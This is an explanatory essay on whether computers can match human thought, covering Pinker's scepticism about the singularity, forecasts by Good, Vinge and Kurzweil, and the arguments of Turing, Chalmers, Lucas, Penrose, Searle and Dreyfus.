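# Can computers match human thought, and is an imagined future evidence? Steven Pinker, other sceptics and the forecasters

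## What Pinker said in 2008, and the separate questions in it

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University who writes about language and the mind, is one of the best-known doubters of the technological singularity, a supposed period of runaway change that machines would bring about by improving themselves. The idea raises an older question, whether a computer could ever match human thought. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, with short statements from scientists, engineers and investors. Pinker's statement, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), is four sentences long. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and wrote that a person's ability to visualise a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities,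 mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which he said were all staples of futuristic fantasy when he was a child and had never arrived. He ended by saying that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

In the table that accompanied the statements, Pinker's answer on when the singularity would come was "never, ever". His answer on machine consciousness had two parts.

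The contributors were responding to an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He concluded from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted even more in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he claims to have found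 a "law of accelerating returns". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* summarises the law as bringing true artificial intelligence, human immortality and fantastic nanoengineering within a very few decades.

Pinker's line about pixie dust is aimed at a calculation that enthusiasts rely on, which the science writer John Horgan set out in his article for IEEE Spectrum. Suppose the brain has one quadrillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and each handles ten signals a second on average. The brain then performs 10 quadrillion operations a second, a figure that supercomputers seemed likely to pass within a decade. But the calculation doesn't show which operations a machine would have to perform in order to think. Vinge had partly conceded this in 1993. He expected the software to be tricky, with false starts, and thought self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware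 substantially more powerful than the brain. He still based his date on the growth in hardware power, and to that extent Pinker's complaint applies to him too.

The singularity of 2008 also combined several promises, and a person could reject the whole while still accepting much of it. In his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette aimed most of his mockery at people who hope to upload their minds into computers and live for ever. Yet he called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer, and he thought someone would eventually re-create its functions in a machine, though it might take as long as 400 years.

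### Possible, feasible, likely, and by when

Pinker's phrase "likely or even possible" contains two questions, and two others are closely related: whether something is feasible, and when it will happen. Something is *possible in principle* if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, however difficult it is or whatever it costs. It is *feasible* if people could achieve it with the time, knowledge and resources they could actually have. Whether it is *likely* also depends on whether anyone will want it enough to try. Anything likely must be feasible, and anything feasible must be possible, but the reverse does not follow. No law of physics forbids a city under a dome, for instance, so Pinker's list of absent technologies is evidence about what people get round to building, but very little evidence about what is possible.

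In a later interview, the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pinker said he saw nothing mysterious that would stop a silicon system from doing what a human brain can do, and called it "possible in principle". He added that whether it ever happens depends on how clever the engineers are and whether people want it at all. As a comparison, he said nobody has made an exact synthetic substitute for wood because the last steps of copying it aren't worth the trouble when real wood is available, not because wood is magical. He suspected that nobody would make an exact artificial copy of the human mind either, because people who want a tool to diagnose cancer or predict the weather want it to do better than a person and don't care whether it works like one.

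That is a sensible argument about copies, but it is much weaker against the kind of *human-level machine intelligence* most forecasters care about, which is a machine that does the full range of human intellectual tasks at least as well as people do, by whatever means. (Many writers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) A machine that worked as a tireless research chemist would be in obvious demand and, unlike synthetic wood, would have no cheap natural substitute.

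Several other contributors to the 2008 report were sceptical, as Pinker was, but their doubts were mainly about timing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held that people are machines, that in principle nothing prevents engineers from replicating the rules of the brain in silicon and steel, and that the result would have genuine human-level intelligence. But he strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030, and he expected gradual improvement rather than a single event. He wrote that machines still lacked the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that getting all of these into one machine might take 10 years or 100. Douglas Hofstadter, who models mental processes on computers, allowed that the singularity might happen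 someday but doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law of improving chips is named, thought it unlikely, at least for a long time, and admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way.

A summary can easily lose these distinctions. The special report's chart of who believed what listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a true believer who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom objected that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence a less than 50% probability by 2033.

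Bostrom's figure is a *forecast*, or half of one: a claim about the future definite enough for someone to score it later, usually because it comes with a probability and a date. A *scenario* is a detailed story of how the future might go, and in itself carries no claim about how likely that future is. Vinge's article in the 2008 report contains both. He described five routes to superhuman intelligence:

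- artificial intelligence in computers;
- people whose interfaces with computers amplify their own intelligence;
- biological improvement of the brain;
- humanity together with its networks and databases;
- a worldwide web of tiny embedded processors, which he called Digital Gaia.

Those are scenarios, but Vinge also made a forecast when he stood by his limit of 2030, provided that no catastrophe intervened. The forecast is loose, because "surprised" doesn't specify a probability. Pinker's remark about imagination is a fair criticism of a scenario that rests on imagination alone. Vinge's date also rested on a trend, so a critic of the date has to show what is wrong with the trend or with the inference from it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann tried to do this in the same issue. His *Singular Simplicity* (2008) attacked the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. In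 reply, Vinge partly conceded the point, agreeing that people who use trends for outright forecasting are asking for embarrassment.

### Matching people and far exceeding them

Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far better than any person. People disagree about how quickly a machine that only equals humans would lead to one like that. Vinge thought it would happen quickly. He wrote in 1993 that if engineers can create human equivalence at all, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. In 2008 he said that computers will be as smart as humans, but only briefly.

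Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, accepted nearly all of this but rejected the last step. He told IEEE Spectrum that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quite soon, but that this will not lead to runaway growth, because exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and these are always limited. Like Pinker, he therefore answers "never" to the singularity, but he expects machines that many people would call superhuman.

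The meaning of "far exceeding" is unclear. Vinge distinguished a weak version, in which the machine has a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from a strong version, in which its mind is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong version, because a dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight. Most writers now use *superintelligence* for a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Pinker objects partly to the word. In 2022 he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about what would follow from making AI models ever larger. Aaronson reported that one of their main disagreements was whether any coherent concept of superintelligence exists, which he himself believed, with qualifications.

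Pinker said "never, ever" about a runaway to superintelligence and "possible in principle" about a machine that can do what a brain does, which mostly reconciles the two statements.

### Performance and inner experience

Good's version of the singularity does not depend on a conscious machine, although Zorpette wrote that the idea is central to every version. Good's argument needs a machine that is very good at designing machines, and it works just as well if that machine is not conscious.

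Pinker separates the question of whether machines would have subjective experience from the question of what they can do. In the Lex Fridman interview, he set aside consciousness in the sense of registering one's surroundings or internal state, and asked whether an artificial system would have subjective experience, such as the redness a person feels on seeing red. He said, "I don't know and I don't think I can know". He called the question largely philosophical and moved on to what machines can do.

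The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in the 2008 report, also distinguished performance from experience, but they argued that experience doesn't require much performance. They cited brain-damaged patients, infants and animals as evidence that a creature can be conscious without language, working memory or self-reflection. A conscious machine might therefore be able to do rather little. They thought engineers would eventually build one, and proposed testing it by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description of what is going on. No program of the time came close to passing. Chatbots that accept images now routinely write such descriptions, but hardly anyone thinks this settles whether they experience anything.

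### Computation, and four different denials

Understanding what the better-known critics of machine intelligence reject requires a few terms from computing. A *computation* is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or numbers according to rules. An *algorithm* is a set of such rules, such as the method of long division taught in schools. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a *Turing machine*, that carries out algorithms. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing's thesis was that such machines can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. A laptop or a data centre is faster and more convenient, but a Turing machine with enough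 time could compute anything they can. A proof that Turing machines cannot do something therefore applies to every ordinary computer. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, cites Turing's thesis to support his view that reasoning is a kind of calculation.

A *neural network* is a computation loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. An algorithm runs through many examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors, so nobody has to write out the rules for recognising a face, for example. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very big neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by making one such prediction, adding it to the text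 and predicting again. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, so a sound argument that no algorithm can think would apply to them as much as to a program written line by line.

Vinge cited the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the American philosopher John Searle as critics who had given widely respected arguments against the practicality of machine sapience. Penrose holds that human mathematical insight includes something that no algorithm can reproduce. Searle supposes for the sake of argument that a program could answer exactly as a person would, but denies that running it is enough for understanding. More recently, Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI in industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued that the human mind belongs to a class of complex systems that no one can model mathematically with the accuracy an engineer would need. Pinker doesn't agree with any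 of these critics about what is possible in principle.

| Critic | Denies | Grants, or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker | That a singularity is coming, and that being able to imagine one is evidence for it | A silicon system could in principle do what a brain does; whether it would have experiences, nobody may be able to know |
| Penrose | That any algorithm can reproduce human mathematical insight | A device that exploits physics not yet discovered might do so |
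| Searle | That running a program is enough for understanding | A program might behave just as a person does; the brain is itself a machine that thinks |
| Landgrebe and Smith | That anyone can model the human mind well enough to build its equal in software | Computers can outdo people at narrow, well-defined tasks |

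## The case that computers can match human thought in principle

Pinker's view that a silicon system could do what a brain does goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that reasoning is a kind of reckoning, in which a person adds and subtracts ideas. Pinker calls this one of the great ideas in human history. It suggests that machines can perhaps reason, since they can add. But ideas are about things in the world, and a machine that understands nothing would seem to have no way of ensuring that its results are true of those things.

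A machine can reason without using the meanings of its symbols, as long as its rules are consistent with those meanings. Suppose a device stores sentences and has one rule, which is to print "all A are C" whenever it has stored "all A are B" and "all B are C". Given "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals are warm-blooded", it prints "all whales are warm-blooded". It only has to check that the word "mammals" has the same shape in both sentences, so it would handle nonsense words just as well. If the sentences it starts from are true, everything it prints is also true.

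### One machine that can imitate others

An ordinary Turing machine has a fixed table of instructions and does one job. In 1936 Turing also described a *universal* machine, which can do the job of any Turing machine. Someone writes the other machine's table in code on the universal machine's tape, and the universal machine looks up the entries and carries them out. To do this it needs a memory for instructions and data and a mechanism for obeying the instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) therefore describes it as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer.

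Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an example small enough to work through by hand. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless someone holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A short table describes everything the wheel can do:

| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp now |
|---|---|---|---|
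| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

A computer that stores this table can imitate the wheel. Suppose the wheel starts at position 1, and the lever is off for two seconds, on for one and then off for one. The computer looks up positions 2, 3, 3 and 1, and outputs that the lamp is dark, lit, lit and dark. With a different table, it can imitate a different machine. The wheel has only three possible states, while the computer that Turing used at Manchester had so many that their number would take about 50,000 digits to write out, but a large enough computer could imitate it in the same way.

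Universality means that a machine's material doesn't matter in theory, although it greatly affects speed. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished nineteenth-century design for a computer, was to be entirely mechanical, but Turing pointed out that it was equivalent, in a sense, to the electronic machines of his own day. He concluded that brains and computers are only superficially similar in using electricity, and that anyone comparing them should look at what they do.

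### From model nerve cells to a theory of the mind

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts connected this kind of mathematics with the brain. Their model nerve cell either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of the cells that feed it are firing, unless a blocking signal stops it. A cell with two inputs acts as a logical "and" if it needs both to fire, and as an "or" if it needs only one. The blocking signal makes "not" possible. Engineers can build all of a computer's arithmetic from these three operations, so a large enough network of model cells can do the same arithmetic.

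McCulloch and Pitts showed that parts roughly like the brain's can compute. They did not establish that the brain works the way their networks do, and real nerve cells are much messier. Pinker counts the networks among the twentieth-century work that vindicated Hobbes.

The *computational theory of mind* is the view that thinking is information processing, which a physical device other than a brain could also carry out. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker credits the name to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and explains how the theory accounts for knowledge, reasoning and purpose. On this theory, knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that correspond systematically to states of the world, as tree rings correspond to a tree's age. Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform these patterns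 while preserving the correspondence, as the device that prints sentences about whales does. A system has a purpose if it compares the current state with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does in a very simple way.

Pinker calls artificial intelligence an "existence proof" of the theory, which is a little strong. A working program proves that information processing is enough for whatever the program can do, but not that a brain does it the same way, or that information processing is enough for everything a brain can do.

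Pinker accepted in his 2015 essay that a machine could in principle "duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind". He still thought it unlikely in practice, because he saw no strong enough motive to build one.

### Turing's substitute for "Can machines think?"

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and proposed a test to replace it. In his *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

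Typing hides the players' bodies and voices, so the game tests only intellectual ability. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. His imaginary witness takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100, as a person might.

A machine could fail Turing's test and still think, because its thinking might be too unlike a person's for it to imitate one well. Similarly, a man pretending to be a computer would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing admitted that the objection was very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be built that passes.

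Turing asked whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the imitation game. Since every digital computer can imitate every other if it has enough storage, he could ask instead whether there is a programme that would make one particular computer, given enough storage and speed, play the game well. A sceptic who accepts the test therefore has to argue that no such programme exists, or that nobody could find it.

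Turing had no proof that a computer could play the imitation game well, and said he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". But he did propose ways to build one. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, so about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested a quicker method, which was to write a programme that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

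### Procedures and physical systems

Turing's thesis about step-by-step procedures does not by itself show that a machine could reproduce human insight, because it covers only *effective* procedures, which exclude insight by definition. It is now usually called the *Church-Turing thesis*, because the American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent one. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, an effective procedure has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. Turing was thinking of the clerks, then called "computers", who did calculations by rote.

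Church's thesis does not imply that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Church and Turing's arguments for it were about clerks following rules, and a brain may do things that are not effective procedures. Philosophers have sometimes drawn the inference anyway, including Searle, who wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially.

The case for thinking computers therefore needs a claim about physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. This principle would cover the brain whether or not the brain follows rules. Deutsch held that a Turing machine could not perfectly simulate a classical system, because the machine moves in separate steps while classical quantities such as position vary continuously. He instead described a universal quantum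 computer, and stated without proof that it could simulate every system the principle covers.

A weaker version of the principle, better suited to ordinary computers, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Whether this is true is an open question. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics could start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate to arbitrary accuracy. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

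None of this is much reason to think that the brain can't be simulated. It does mean that the case rests partly on evidence about the physical world, so a discovery could overturn it. Landgrebe and Smith's doubt about modelling the mind is a separate difficulty.

Turing had already considered the point about continuity. He agreed that the nervous system does not move in separate steps, and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse might make a large difference to the next. But a machine doesn't have to predict a particular brain to match its abilities. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for pi could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little over half the time. Its answers would not always match the analyser's,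 but an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart. In the same way, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the brain it was copied from and still think as well.

### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, set out the case in numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. His main argument is about copying the brain:

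1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be such an intelligence before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system in which the parts and their interactions obey laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to fit that definition. To *emulate* the brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and "before long" means within centuries. He supports the second premise partly by claiming that a simulation can come arbitrarily close to the smallest physical processes, so for ordinary computers he relies on something like the weaker form of Deutsch's principle.

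The qualification in the conclusion covers disasters, deliberate prevention and lack of interest. Pinker's doubt about motivation falls under the last of these, so he could accept every premise and still expect that nobody will ever build the machine.

Other critics do reject a premise. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas rejects premise 1, for reasons connected with Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic. Penrose and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reject premise 2, at least for machines that compute. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block reject premise 3 because they think an emulation might have no mind. Contributors to a symposium on Chalmers's paper raised further objections. As Awret (2012) reads them in *Introduction*, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects premises 1 and 2 because she thinks the brain is not computational, and the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen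 seems to reject both because he thinks the brain is inseparable from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely, which counts against premise 2.

Chalmers replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that an artificial intelligence need not be a computer of the usual sort. This is a good answer to Dreyfus, who denied that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules but could allow that it works more like a neural network, and neural networks run on ordinary computers. The reply is weaker against Penrose because it does not refute his claim that no *computer* can do what a mathematician does.

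Chalmers responds to Searle and Block by stipulating that intelligence here means behaviour. That definition suits a question about what machines can do, but it does not address their objection about understanding. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answers Heylighen that engineers could also simulate the brain's environment or give the machine a body, although this might take more resources.

Chalmers cannot entirely rule out one objection, which is that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. He has some sympathy with non-physical views of consciousness, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences the brain in a way a machine could not reproduce.

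### What evolution adds

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, without foresight or miracles, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In 1950 Turing compared changes to his child machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter could trace the cause of a weakness and think of a remedy. Pinker said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that size alone would not give a neural network structure and knowledge, but that suitable engineering might, since people are neural networks themselves and natural selection did something equivalent to engineering on their brains.

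One objection to the evolution argument is that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve must live on such a planet, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom responded to this objection in the symposium, partly by noting that some kinds of intelligence have evolved more than once, for example in octopuses, and repeated success is harder to attribute to luck. Chalmers agreed that this helps but still gave the evolution argument a secondary role, partly because hundreds of millions of years of natural history may contain complexity that people can't replace with something simpler.

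The luck objection is mainly about whether people could repeat the achievement in a reasonable time. Even a single lucky success proves that matter can be arranged to think, so intelligence of this kind is possible in principle. It doesn't prove that a computer can be such an arrangement. That still depends on whether a computer can simulate the brain or equal it by another route.

### Method, cost and date

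A problem can be computable and still take too long to solve in practice. A standard method in logic tests whether a formula is true in all circumstances by listing every combination of true and false for the statements in it, one per line. Ten statements need 1,024 lines. A hundred need more than a million trillion trillion, so nobody could carry out the method, even though it is mechanical. Universality assumes unlimited time and memory, so the case in principle gives no estimate of what a thinking machine would cost to build or run.

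The case in principle doesn't specify a method. Chalmers mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only that direct programming will succeed. Emulation might not require a theory of how thought works, but it would require detailed knowledge of the brain's cells and connections that nobody has. A learning machine could do without that knowledge, but its builders would have to find a learning procedure and a course of training that work, and the case in principle doesn't establish how long that will take.

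Chalmers's arguments only loosely constrain when computers will match human thought, and a person could accept both of them while disagreeing with every estimate he gives. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level artificial intelligence before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In his later reply to the symposium, he allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever internal structure remained, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

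### Whether the machine would have experiences

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person, and that people usually follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet, explaining that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but argued that nobody has to solve the mystery before finding out whether a machine can play the imitation game.

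Pinker draws the line in much the same place, and concedes that the computational theory has never explained why there is any first-person experience. He once thought theories about this could never be tested. He later imagined a robot that monitors its own systems and asks scientific questions. He wrote that if it asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that any sufficiently complicated system of this kind has them. A language model could hardly ask this unprompted, because its training text is full of people asking the same question.

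## The arguments from logic, bodily skill and understanding

Some critics rejected a premise of Chalmers's argument long before he wrote it down. Lucas and Penrose rely on a theorem of mathematical logic, Dreyfus on the way people acquire skills, and Searle on an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language. Their arguments, if correct, would rule out very different things, though people often cite them all as showing that computers can't think.

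### A statement that a machine cannot prove

A *formal system* is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is *consistent* if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

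Gödel gave every symbol a number, and combined the numbers so that each statement and each proof also had its own number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, which the system can carry out. He used this code to construct a statement about numbers, usually known as G, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, a calculation inside the system would confirm that the proof exists. The system would then prove both G and its denial, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G. That is what G means, so G is true.

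Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can do. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone with enough paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Everything the machine can produce as true would then be a theorem of the resulting formal system. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G, which the machine cannot produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.

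Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a new system with a new G. A programmer could write a rule that adds all such statements in turn, without end. But the rule would still be finite and definite, so a machine that followed it would have a G too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to specify a machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

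Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who outdid one machine in this way would not have outdone them all, since another machine might answer a question that the first could not. Lucas had a fair reply to the last point, since a model of the mind would have to be one particular machine and he only needs to beat whichever one his opponent chooses, but the point about human error is harder for him to answer.

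### Knowing that one is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then its G is true. In 1960 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G itself is true, which the machine can't prove if it is consistent, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the machine reproduces all of a person's mathematical reasoning, the person can't know that the machine is consistent without knowing that their own reasoning is consistent.

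Lucas saw the difficulty and spent much of his paper on it. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove its G along with every falsehood. Lucas replied that people refuse to assert just anything, and that when they notice they have contradicted themselves by mistake, they take back one of the statements. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and that people can in a sense decide to be consistent.

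But someone can resolve to correct contradictions without knowing that none remain. Lucas mentioned that naive set theory, the common-sense account of collections, turned out to be contradictory, and he admitted that the same could conceivably happen to arithmetic. Hardly anyone expects it to, but his argument needs more than confidence in arithmetic. A machine equal to a mathematician would reproduce all of her reasoning, including her less certain judgements, so she would have to know that all of it was consistent.

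A machine can also make mistakes and correct them. Lucas held that Gödel's results would still apply to such a machine, because any definite rules for revising its opinions would form a system with a G. His argument confuses the rules a computer's circuits follow with the statements it prints. A computer can print "2 + 2 = 5" while every circuit works perfectly. If it prints its best guesses, as a language model does, those guesses need not be the theorems of any consistent system. Nothing in Gödel's work then prevents it from printing G and being right, though it will be wrong about other things, as the mathematician will. Turing said in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

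The philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. He invented a sentence which means that Lucas cannot consistently assert that same sentence. Everyone else can assert it and be right, but this is not evidence that they have a superior kind of mind.

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he concluded, more carefully, that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. He also gave a new argument, which is roughly this. Suppose a mathematician learns that a certain program captures all her reasoning. She believes her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that the program is sound, and that it remains sound if she adds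 the information she has just learnt. She can therefore see that the enlarged program's G is true. But the enlarged program cannot prove its own G, although it was supposed to capture everything she could conclude from that information. Penrose inferred that no such program exists.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the mathematician's belief that she is sound. Given some modest further assumptions, that belief leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. If so, she should give up the belief, and Penrose's conclusion no longer follows. Penrose's proposal that the brain exploits undiscovered physics would then need support from physics and neuroscience, because logic provides very little.

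In 1967 another American philosopher, Paul Benacerraf, showed that on Lucas's reasoning a person may well be a machine, as long as the person cannot find out which one. This odd result does not stop engineers from building a machine that equals a person, because they don't have to know its formal system or prove it consistent. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, as the people who train neural networks are today.

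The argument is about performance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, and the computational theory of mind is false. But the shortfall in performance would be tiny. Lucas accepted that machines might one day reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and he called the question he thought they could not answer niggling, even trivial. He also accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might answer it correctly, but he would then have said that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. So even if his argument were sound, it would give no reason to expect computers to fall short in medicine, engineering or most of mathematics.

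### What rules leave out

Dreyfus started from the programs that people were writing. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him as a consultant to evaluate its work on AI (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each had an early, dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulty. In translation, for example, researchers quickly produced a mechanical dictionary that converted a text piece by piece. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting high-quality translation.

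Dreyfus traced these difficulties to programs' need for separate, unambiguous facts, whereas people can cope when nobody has listed what is relevant. His example was betting on a horse race. A machine that considered only each horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than an average tipster. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that kept to a fixed list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. According to Dreyfus, people keep such possibilities on the fringe of consciousness without examining each one.

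Context causes a similar problem. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend partly on that word. Even in chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of these depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who tries to define "danger" exactly will therefore end up with a circular definition. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

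Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the sense of relevance depends on having a body. As the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger summarised the idea in his preface, people perceive a meaningful whole first and break it into parts only if they need to, because their bodies give them a practical mastery of their surroundings that they never have to analyse. Oettinger was surprised that, on this view, lacking a body limits a digital computer more than lacking a mind does. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body from parts sufficiently like a person's. He was attacking the idea that a digital computer would be enough.

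Dreyfus later applied this account of skill to *expert systems*, programs that follow rules obtained by questioning specialists. In *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), he and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research, described how someone learns to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as keeping two hundred feet behind the next car at twenty-five miles an hour. With experience, the driver listens to the engine, notices how a pedestrian is behaving and recognises a driver who may be drunk. An expert slows down at the right moment without deciding to. The brothers believed that the expert recognises thousands of particular situations instead of following rules. They argued that an expert who has to state rules can only go back to the beginner's, so a program built on those rules will outdo beginners but never experts.

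Their best figures concerned Internist-I, a program for medical diagnosis. Doctors had compared it with two groups of physicians on nineteen patients with a total of forty-three confirmed conditions. The program missed eighteen, a team of hospital clinicians missed fifteen, and a committee of specialists missed eight. The trial was small, and the program missed only three more than the clinicians, but the specialists were clearly better than both.

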